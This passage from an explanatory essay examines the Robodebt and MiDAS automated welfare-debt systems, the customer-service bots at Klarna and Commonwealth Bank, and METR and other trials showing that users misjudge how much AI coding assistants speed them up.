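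| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises that the law doesn't permit the method | The Department of Social Services pays the bill and leaves the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for averaging in a court case | The department tries to end the case without a ruling, and seeks further advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reaches the same view | The government stops relying on averaging alone eight weeks later |

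The commission's main explanation was pressure to deliver savings. The government had already counted the money towards a balanced budget, so stopping the scheme would have left a gap. Officials knew what ministers wanted, and some were afraid to bring them bad news. In January 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of the department about the scheme's faults, and the commission found that her concerns went unanswered.

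The Ombudsman's investigation made things worse. Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over and falsely claimed that the department had since changed its plans. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system had technical faults but calculated debts accurately from the information available. Ministers and officials cited that report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

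Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, made the system easier to use and brought back a manual step before the department averaged anyone's income. But he kept the averaging, and people still had to disprove their debts.

### How an error counted as a success

In early 2017 the department reported that about 80% of the letters it had sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, which seemed to show the scheme was working. Critics called this a 20% error rate. That rate was probably too low, because it assumed that all the debts were real.

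The department counted a debt as a success even if the person had never replied and the only evidence was their averaged income. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. It wrote to former claimants at the addresses in its records, some of them years out of date. If a person didn't answer because the letter went to an old address, the software produced a debt, which raised the success rate.

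A useful measure would have compared a sample of these debts with actual payslips. Results changed once the department revised the process. Under the version that ran from February 2017 to October 2018, about 48% of people who received a letter ended up with no debt. A different mix of cases could explain some of that change, but the change is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mismatch usually meant an overpayment.

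### What Robodebt cost

By 2019 the department could still present the scheme as profitable. It had recovered $785 million and spent about $606 million, a gain of $179 million, according to The Canberra Times' *Four of five robodebt reviews hit with a debt as cost revealed*. Clarke, Michael and Abbas, who studied the scheme as an information system, identified cutting labour costs as one of its two primary purposes. But salaries and administration made up about 84% of the running costs in 2018–19, and the online system had worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions.

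The apparent profit disappeared once the government had to return money it had taken unlawfully. The Royal Commission put the scheme's total cost at $971 million and its savings at $406 million, for a net loss of $565 million.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of the 433,000 did owe money once the department recalculated their debts properly, but the government had pursued all of them without adequate evidence.

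The government promised in 2020 to refund or cancel the debts, and paid a further $112 million in a class action settlement that the court approved in 2021. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or hadn't cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, with $475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

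About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. The fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, about 13 years after the pilots.

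### How MiDAS decided that people had committed fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system looked for conflicts between what claimants and employers had reported. According to claimants' lawsuits, MiDAS then posted questions to the claimant's online account and could issue a fraud finding if the claimant did not answer within ten days. Many of these claimants had gone back to work and no longer checked their accounts.

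Bridge Michigan described MiDAS as "designed to operate without human oversight". The agency also cut about a third of its staff around the time of the launch. Unemployment was falling, so the agency would have needed fewer people anyway, but the cuts left fewer staff to notice mistakes or answer the phone.

A fraud finding was much more serious than an ordinary overpayment. Michigan could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a disputed $1,000 could become a $5,000 debt before interest. The state could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

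### What the 93% figure measured

In late 2016 the state reported that MiDAS had been wrong in 93% of the fraud cases the state had reviewed. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency had re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965. The 93% error rate therefore applies only to the cases reviewed by then, not to the other 31,206.

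The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then widened the review to every fraud finding from that period that nobody had appealed. It published the results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*.

| How the agency had reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
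| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

Most of the reversals involved people who had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat, so MiDAS had often detected a real discrepancy but wrongly classified it as fraud. Other cases involved an error very similar to Robodebt's. An employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits.

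The gap between the 85% and 44% error rates is the best evidence that removing people made the decisions worse, since an investigator can ask someone what happened before deciding that they lied. But the agency didn't assign cases at random, so the ones it sent to investigators may have been different. The comparison also doesn't give an error rate for the process before 2013. Even with investigators involved, an error rate of 44% is terrible. They started from a computer's accusation and perhaps gave it too much weight, as some radiologists may have done with the marks on mammograms.

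The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency refunded $20.8 million. This averaged less than $500 per reversed case, partly because the agency had often not yet collected anything. Its May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, had found that it owed refunds in only 13% of the reversed cases.

Claimants sued in federal and state courts, and in 2017 the state agreed to reform the system. In 2022, nine years after MiDAS began, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state settled that case for $20 million.

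### Who had to prove what

Both agencies treated a person's failure to respond as evidence against them. Under the older Australian process, the department had to show that a person owed money, and it had the legal power to get pay records from employers. Robodebt left people to get the records themselves, without that power. Some of their former employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some people didn't want to tell an old boss that they had been on benefits.

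Shifting the burden of proof made each case cheaper for the department because claimants now did the work, unpaid and often badly. Some paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't prove otherwise. The department's savings estimate left out these losses to claimants. In terms of the adoption rule, the government's expected share of the loss was close to zero.

Externalised costs therefore explain much of Robodebt's appeal, but not all of it. Officials also overestimated how much money they could recover, so the scheme would have disappointed them even if they had cared only about the budget. The government eventually bore much more of the loss than it had expected. The New Daily put the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. But the department had at least four ministers between 2015 and 2019, so most of those who announced the savings did not have to arrange the refunds.

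### Appeals as a slow error signal

In both Robodebt and MiDAS, appeals worked slowly and reached only a small share of the errors. In principle, appeals should reveal a bad system, because people who receive a wrong decision complain, a judge or tribunal corrects it, and the agency learns from the correction.

Michigan's figures show how misleading it can be to judge a system's accuracy by appeals. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, while another 62,784 were never appealed. State auditors found that judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If that share held for all 4,955, successful appeals would have overturned about 7% of all the fraud findings. Adding the findings that the agency later reversed itself brings the share overturned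 to about 72%. An official who assumed that everyone who didn't appeal was guilty would have underestimated the error rate by about a factor of ten.

Few people appealed, partly because they didn't know they could or found out too late. The auditors also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give people proper notice of the accusations, and the time limit for an appeal could run out before they heard about them. An official could reasonably have objected that the 8% came from an unusual group, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and that would have been a good reason to check a random sample of the rest.

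In Australia, the debt notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt, so it was hard to know what to challenge. When someone appealed and won, the department followed the tribunal's ruling for that person but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level of appeal, which made them easier to ignore. A court could have settled the question for everybody, but the first two challenges didn't reach the Federal Court until 2019.

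The savings, by contrast, entered the Australian budget in May 2015, before the department had sent out most of the letters.

### The case for automating

Both governments had a real problem with people sometimes receiving too much in benefits, usually by accident, because irregular pay is hard to report correctly. Australia's data matching found hundreds of thousands of mismatches, but its officers could check only 20,000 files a year. Recovering overpaid public money is a legitimate aim, and software is a sensible way to search that many records.

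This argument supports using software to choose which cases to check, but not dropping the check. The department could have kept its old process and let officers investigate more files each year until the money they recovered no longer covered the cost, but it never established where that point was. The Royal Commission noted that nobody knows how many of the debts Robodebt recovered were too small to be worth collecting. It also found that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule, despite what ministers had said for years.

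Michigan's later experience gives the strongest support for automation. An audit found that during the pandemic the state overpaid more than $6 billion on claims it should have flagged for review as potentially fraudulent, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). Detroit Free Press' *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims* reported that the agency had temporarily switched off one of its fraud detection tools. These losses are hundreds of times larger than the refunds to people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused, so an agency that abandons detection in response to one bad system can lose far more money than that system did.

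The pandemic came too late to justify how the state used MiDAS in 2013. Governor Gretchen Whitmer later ordered the agency to use software to find suspicious claims that needed further review before it paid them, a much narrower job than deciding that someone is guilty. Review takes staff, and claimants suffer when the agency has too few. In December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations, and Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that it hadn't made payments in nearly 80% of them.

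## Customer service bots at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Customers who get bad service can take their money elsewhere, unlike people who depend on a welfare agency. A company should therefore bear more of the consequences of a bad system than Australia's government expected to bear for Robodebt, and should notice the problem sooner. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Commonwealth Bank, the largest bank in Australia, both used AI to take over work from customer service staff, and both publicly changed course in 2025. The evidence that Klarna's bot failed is weak, although many headlines presented the company's change of course as proof. Commonwealth Bank's clearest mistake was in its staffing plan.

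### Klarna's first month

Klarna lets online shoppers pay later or in instalments. Early in 2024 it launched a chat assistant built on OpenAI's models. On 27 February it published results from the first month, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024) reprints. The bot had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Klarna expected the bot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

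The bot took over work from agents employed by Klarna's outside suppliers, as chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna had needed about 3,000 of these agents on average, and now needed a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for the suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

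The bot handled two thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents. Some agents may have answered phones or emails, which would explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because the bot's chats were short and simple.

Klarna said the bot was "on par with human agents" on customer satisfaction, but the announcement did not include the survey question, the number of responses or a breakdown by type of problem. Companies usually get such scores by asking customers to rate a conversation just after it ends, which can miss people who gave up halfway. If the bot mostly confirmed payments while people handled disputed purchases, it could have matched their scores while performing worse, because customers with easy questions are easier to please. Easier questions could also explain why resolution time fell from 11 minutes to 2. A fair test would randomly assign the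 same kinds of question to the bot or to people.

One outside test was fairly favourable. Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spent 15 minutes trying to make Klarna's bot say something false and couldn't. It mostly repeated Klarna's help pages, added details of his order, and quickly passed other requests to a person. It also held the same conversation in Hungarian, his native language. The bot's caution had some value, since an Air Canada chatbot had invented a refund policy and the airline had to compensate the customer. But it also limited the bot to the simplest part of the job, which other companies had automated years earlier with recorded menus and help pages.

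Siemiatkowski later admitted that Klarna hadn't been especially good at either, according to March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. He also said that outsourced agents had "limited product knowledge" and followed rigid templates. The process that the AI replaced was therefore weak, and a company with good help pages and well-trained staff would gain less by copying Klarna. Investors seem to have drawn a broader conclusion, because shares in the call centre company Teleperformance fell sharply after the announcement.

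### "Lower quality"

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna's cost-cutting had gone too far and that "what you end up having is lower quality". The interview, printed in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), leaves it unclear whether he meant the bot, the outsourced agents or both. He was describing a plan to replace the few thousand outsourced agents with people Klarna would recruit itself, such as students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic customers. They would log in and work remotely in what he called an "Uber type of setup", which Klarna was piloting with two agents.

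He also promised that customers would always be able to reach a person, although he had told CBS News much the same in 2024. A spokesperson said that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

A week later Siemiatkowski said that the headlines about a retreat were wrong. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the bot was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, work that had previously taken about 800 people. It still covered two thirds of chats, and could now tell customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services. The new human agents would take over more demanding conversations that Klarna had been outsourcing.

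These numbers are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The bot's workload apparently rose from 700 agents' worth to 800, while the number of cases it handled each month fell from 2.3 million conversations to 1.3 million errands. One errand may take several conversations, or the bot may have taken on longer tasks. Klarna also gave the same figures for satisfaction, speed and repeat inquiries as in the first month, so it's unclear whether the company had measured them again.

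Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the trade publication CX Dive that customers had complained about generic answers and that the bot couldn't deal with complicated questions. March reported a similar view from Siemiatkowski, who thought that AI often handled basic tasks more efficiently than people, but that customers with complex problems tended to be happier with a skilled agent.

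In Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025), Siemiatkowski wrote that he and other senior managers had listened to recordings of customers and reviewed feedback every week since the beginning of the year. He didn't say that this led to the change in May, but listening to calls is a good way to find problems that an average score hides.

### Who lost their jobs

Klarna cut about 800 employees in 2022. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of them were customer service agents and that the cause was a change in investor sentiment. The timing supports him. Klarna's valuation fell from $45.6 billion in 2021 to $6.7 billion in 2022, while its partnership with OpenAI began in 2023 and the bot launched in 2024. The popular account, in which Klarna fired its customer service staff, discovered that the bot couldn't do the work, and hired people back, is mostly wrong.

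AI played a larger part in Klarna's next reduction in staff. The company stopped recruiting in late 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 two years later, according to share-offering documents reported by Banking Dive. Klarna attributed the fall to a decision to reduce headcount and use AI to become more efficient. But these figures cover Klarna's own employees and exclude the customer service agents, who worked for its suppliers.

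According to CX Dive, Siemiatkowski has since said that none of those agents lost their jobs either, because the suppliers moved them to other clients. The suppliers would know better than Klarna whether this is true. If some agents did lose work, Klarna's reported savings wouldn't include their losses.

### What the bot saved

Klarna's share-offering documents put the bot's savings for 2024 at $39 million, close to the $40 million forecast, according to The Information. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell by $37 million that year, to $203 million. But the financial technology newsletter Fintech Takes pointed out that this spending had fallen by $47 million the year before, when there was no bot. Siemiatkowski had described the $40 million as a saving against a budget, so it can't be checked against these totals.

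Customer service spending then stopped falling. Quarterly figures from Klarna and CX Dive add up to about $149 million for the first three quarters of 2025, compared with $146 million a year earlier. But Klarna's revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, so the bot may still have been saving money. According to CX Dive, customer service cost $0.19 per transaction in early 2025, down from $0.32 two years earlier, although the bot was running for only about half of those two years.

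Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) show revenue up 27% on the year before and net income of $9 million, compared with a loss of $53 million. Klarna partly credited "AI-enabled productivity gains" for its operating costs growing more slowly than revenue. The bot does not appear to have ruined the company, but the results of a whole payments business are little guide to how well it answers questions.

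### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. Campbell's (2025) *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* describes 90 job cuts, including these 45. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

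A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is small for 45 people, at about 44 calls each, or nine a day. Assuming ten minutes per call, those calls would take about 333 hours, the work of roughly nine people on a 38-hour week. The average call would have to last 51 minutes for the reduction to account for all 45 jobs. The bank may also have expected other savings, since sorting calls well can shorten the ones that staff still answer.

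However, the staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising and that managers were scrambling to offer overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took a dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On 21 August, four days before the next hearing, news outlets reported that the bank had reversed the cuts. Chalmers (2025) reported in *Commonwealth Bank backtracks on AI job cuts, apologises for 'error'* that the bank had apologised and let the 45 people choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

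The bank admitted less than the union alleged. It said that its assessment of the 45 roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), Investing.com's summary of a newspaper report, reports that the bank also conceded that workloads had increased. The details about overtime and team leaders come from the union. The bank's admission was about how many staff it needed, not the quality of the bot's answers.

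Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that demand grew by 3,000 calls a week and the bot took 2,000. Staff would then have 1,000 more calls a week than before, even though the bot did what the bank claimed. Demand can grow for reasons unrelated to the bot, such as a new fee or a technical fault, but some of the extra calls may also come from customers whose problems the bot didn't solve the first time.

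### Containment

Containment is the share of contacts that never reach a person. Companies also use the word deflection for steering contacts away from staff. Both measures appeal to companies because a phone system can count them automatically and each call that stays with the bot looks like a saving. But the system may count a call as contained even if the customer hung up in frustration or went to a branch instead.

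In this constructed example, 1,000 customers each have one problem. The bot first solves 400 problems and passes the other 600 to staff, who solve them. The company then makes it harder to reach a person. The bot still solves 400 problems, but 300 customers get through to staff and 300 hang up. Of the 300 who hang up, 200 call again and insist on speaking to someone, and 100 give up. An ordinary call takes staff 8 minutes, while a repeat call takes 12 because the customer is annoyed and has to explain everything again.

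| | Easy to reach a person | Hard to reach a person |
|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Calls that stay with the bot | 400 | 700 |
| Containment | 40% | 58% |
| Calls that staff answer | 600 | 500 |
| Staff time | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Problems solved | 1,000 | 900 |

Containment has risen by 18 percentage points, but the bot solves no more problems. Staff answer 100 fewer calls only because 100 people have given up, and the longer repeat calls use up all the time saved. If the bot had to fail the 200 persistent customers twice before they reached a person, containment would rise to 64%, because each failed attempt would count as a success.

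A better measure is the share of customers whose problem is solved within, say, a week without further contact through any channel. Klarna's figure for repeat inquiries is closer to this than containment is, and would have revealed the problem in the example, but it doesn't count people who give up. Klarna's bot passed Orosz to a person quickly when he tested it, though, so customers who couldn't reach a person probably account for little of its two-thirds share of chats.

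A software engineer who had worked at Citibank also told Orosz about an older case. Around 2008, the engineer said, the bank spent two years automating 95% of its phone support requests and closed a 7,000-person call centre in Mexico. The system annoyed customers. Because the bank worried about losing its most valuable ones, it programmed the system to connect them directly to a person and send everyone else through the automated menus.

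This is one person's recollection, but the decision makes sense under the adoption rule. A bank loses a lot of money when a wealthy customer leaves and almost none when an unprofitable one gives up. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to protect only some customers from a bad bot. Klarna could even gain from some failures, because a customer who can't sort out a payment may end up owing a reminder fee. Consumer fees, mostly reminder fees for late payments, made up 16% of its transaction and service revenue in 2024, according to Fintech Takes. A bot that promptly answers questions about due dates would instead help customers avoid these fees.

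### What staff can see

Commonwealth Bank reversed its decision about a month after announcing it. Klarna took more than a year to revise its approach, and Australia's government took more than four to stop relying on income averaging. The bank moved faster partly because its call centre staff were still there. When a customer gives up on the bot and calls again, the bank's system may record the first call as contained, meaning handled without staff, and the second as an ordinary call, but the employee who answers the second call hears from the customer that the first one failed.

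Staff have an interest in showing that the company needs them. The Finance Sector Union also asked members to send in accounts of increased workloads to strengthen its case, and this method does not produce a representative sample. But the bank could check those accounts against its own call logs and rosters, and the dispute gave it a reason to do so. By contrast, nobody was required to answer the compliance officer Colleen Taylor when she warned the head of her department about Robodebt.

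A company that removes staff before measuring the results loses this source of evidence. Outsourcing also weakens that evidence. Klarna's agents worked for suppliers that stood to lose revenue as the bot took over more chats, so Klarna had reason to discount any objections from them.

### Were the bots bad purchases?

Klarna's decision to adopt its bot probably wasn't a mistake. A saving of $39 million a year, spread over 1.3 million errands a month, is about $2.50 an errand. If each failure cost Klarna a hypothetical $50 in lost business, the bot could fail five percentage points more often than human agents before the saving disappeared. At the first month's volume of 2.3 million conversations, the margin would be about three points. Klarna hasn't shown that the bot stays within either margin, because its published satisfaction scores don't compare the bot and people on the same questions.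 But it kept the bot, gave it harder work and spent more effort on the conversations that people still handled. Klarna seems to have given up too much quality to lower its costs, then adjusted the balance.

Commonwealth Bank got its forecast wrong. It planned for 45 fewer people before it knew how many calls its staff would still have to answer, which is premature automation even if the bot works well. If it had waited a few months, the bank would have paid more in wages but learned whether calls to its staff were falling. It could undo the decision within weeks because it could still offer the same 45 people their jobs.

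## Coding assistants: when users cannot tell that a tool slows them down

Commonwealth Bank's staff complained within weeks that their workload was growing, and the bank reversed its cuts. But people who use a system every day don't always judge it accurately. In early 2025, a group of experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI coding assistants, and afterwards believed the assistants had saved them time.

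Coding assistants did not replace anyone, so the comparison here is with developers programming without AI, measured by how long they take to finish a task. Earlier assistants slowed developers down, but newer ones probably speed them up.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, on large open-source projects. The developers had contributed to these projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

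Developers first listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. On the AI tasks, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on corrections after another developer reviewed the code.

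The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. Their forecasts were even less accurate, with the economists predicting a 39% saving and the machine learning experts 38%.

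The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

### Why the developers slowed down

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The assistants were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. More than half the developers said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did the work himself.

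The projects were also large, with more than a million lines of code on average, and much of what a developer needed to know wasn't written down. For example, a strange-looking line might be there to keep the program working with old data. The developers had learned such things over years on the project, but the assistants lacked this information. The slowdown was greatest on tasks the developers knew well. On unfamiliar tasks, AI could be very useful, and one developer thought it had saved him three hours on a tool he had never used.

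The fifth cause was the developers' optimism. Nobody had to use AI, but developers kept using it because they didn't notice that it was slowing them down. If they had noticed, they could have stopped, and the loss should have been close to zero.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Checking and cleaning up the AI's work took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. METR found evidence against some other explanations for the slowdown, such as outdated models or developers secretly using AI on tasks where it wasn't allowed, but couldn't settle ten more. All of this is suggestive at best, because each comparison uses only a small part of an already small trial.

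The sixteen developers in METR's study were experts working on mature projects with strict standards, so the result is little evidence about beginners or people starting a new program, and METR warned against applying it to them. The effect is uncertain even for similar developers. A reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what repeat trials might find if the effect varied as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. It put the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%, and the plausible range for a repeat trial ran from 55% less time to almost three times as much.

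The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the low end of METR's confidence interval, the developers overestimated the benefit of AI by 22 percentage points.

### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out multi-step tasks on their own. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

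| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the figures alone are weak evidence of a speedup. But METR thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

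A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and does not change the other six, so the total falls from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the work in the trial falls from 14 hours to 12.5, a saving of 11%.

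The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. So the trial may have overstated the slowdown.

TFD (2026), an outside analyst, tried to estimate the bias in the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found a 6% saving across all the data, and a 12% saving on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. A rough allowance for the missing tasks and people raised the overall figure to 20%, but TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large effect. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but that its data couldn't show by how much.

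The refusals matter for any organisation that plans to compare a new tool with the existing process later, because that comparison needs people who are still willing to work without the tool. Within a year of its first trial, METR was struggling to find such people, even though it offered to pay them.

### Later measurements

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) took 5,305 records of seven of its staff working with Claude Code in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The staff appeared to finish these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. METR regards this as an upper limit, because people choose AI for the tasks it does well and also use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. When several of them estimated their own speedup, their estimates were lower than the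 model's.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The gap makes sense if people spend some of the saved time on less important work, such as a dashboard that the project didn't need. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

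The most recent result comes from a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Giving everyone AI avoided the refusal problem but left no comparison with unaided work. The pilot is therefore evidence of how quickly the tools are improving, at least on one task.

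### The speedup illusion

*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error outside programming. The experiment involved 1,237 American adults and 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. One group predicted how long the tasks would take. Another did them, either alone or with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a hidden timer ran.

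People expected the chatbot to save them about 69 seconds per task, but overall it made no significant difference to the time they took. Predictions for working alone were off by less than three seconds on average, while people who used the chatbot took almost a minute longer than predicted. General optimism about getting help doesn't fully explain this error, because people who imagined help from a highly intelligent person expected to save only 17 seconds.

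The chatbot saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. It was worst on a logic problem. People expected it to save them more than two minutes there, but they took almost two minutes longer because its answers were long and hard to follow.

The same researchers, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), then ran three more experiments with 2,691 participants. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports that people expected AI to save 56 seconds a task, but the measured difference was 7.5 seconds. On the easiest tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, people took ten seconds longer with AI. A better model than GPT-4o, which is now old, wouldn't have helped much with these tasks, since GPT-4o had answered within about three seconds in the first experiment. People spent most of the time writing prompts and reading replies.

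Experience with the chatbot made the illusion worse. The researchers randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for the next tasks. Those who had already used AI chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The experiment took place in one session, so the effect may not last.

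### Less effort, less time

One likely reason people misjudge how long a task takes is that AI makes the work easier. In the first experiment by Yu and colleagues, people rated the tasks 0.6 points less demanding on a seven-point scale when they had the chatbot. Writing a request, waiting and skimming a reply can take as long as writing the answer yourself, but it requires less hard thinking. Someone who judges time by how hard they worked will then think less time has passed.

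This fits what some of METR's developers reported. One said working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. They may have wrongly believed it was faster or simply liked it, and METR couldn't separate these explanations.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The experiments mostly compared one group's predictions with another group's times, so they can't show that the people who felt the least effort made the largest errors. In one follow-up experiment, people who freely chose AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, which suggests that effort is not the full explanation.

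Users sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, developers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with the tool but estimated their gain at about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). An employer therefore can't correct a survey by subtracting a standard amount from the speedups users report, because users may have underestimated them.

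Easier work benefits developers, and a developer who is less tired may do better work later in the day. But the employer pays for any extra time the work takes, so if it bought the tool to save time, developers' opinions are a poor test of whether the tool worked.

### When users judge the pilot

Many organisations decide whether to keep a tool by trying it with some of their staff and asking them whether it helped. In METR's first trial, this method would have approved a tool that slowed the work down. Suppose a company with 100 developers got the same answers, believed that tasks took 20% less time, and cut the team to 80. If tasks really took 19% longer, the 80 developers would finish only about two thirds of the work that the 100 had done.

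Researchers rely on users' opinions too. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites a review which found that surveys of developers' satisfaction were the most common way to measure productivity. The study itself used activity records from tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Engineers' odds of trying GitHub's Copilot agent were about three times as high where more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had recently used it. People in the same department may have similar work to do, which could explain part of this, but Rogers's theory also predicts it. If those colleagues misjudge the tool, their mistaken opinion can spread along with its use.

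Microsoft engineers who adopted Copilot or Claude Code also merged about 24% more pull requests (code changes submitted for other developers to review) than they would have otherwise. This is much better evidence than a survey, but it doesn't measure how valuable the changes were.

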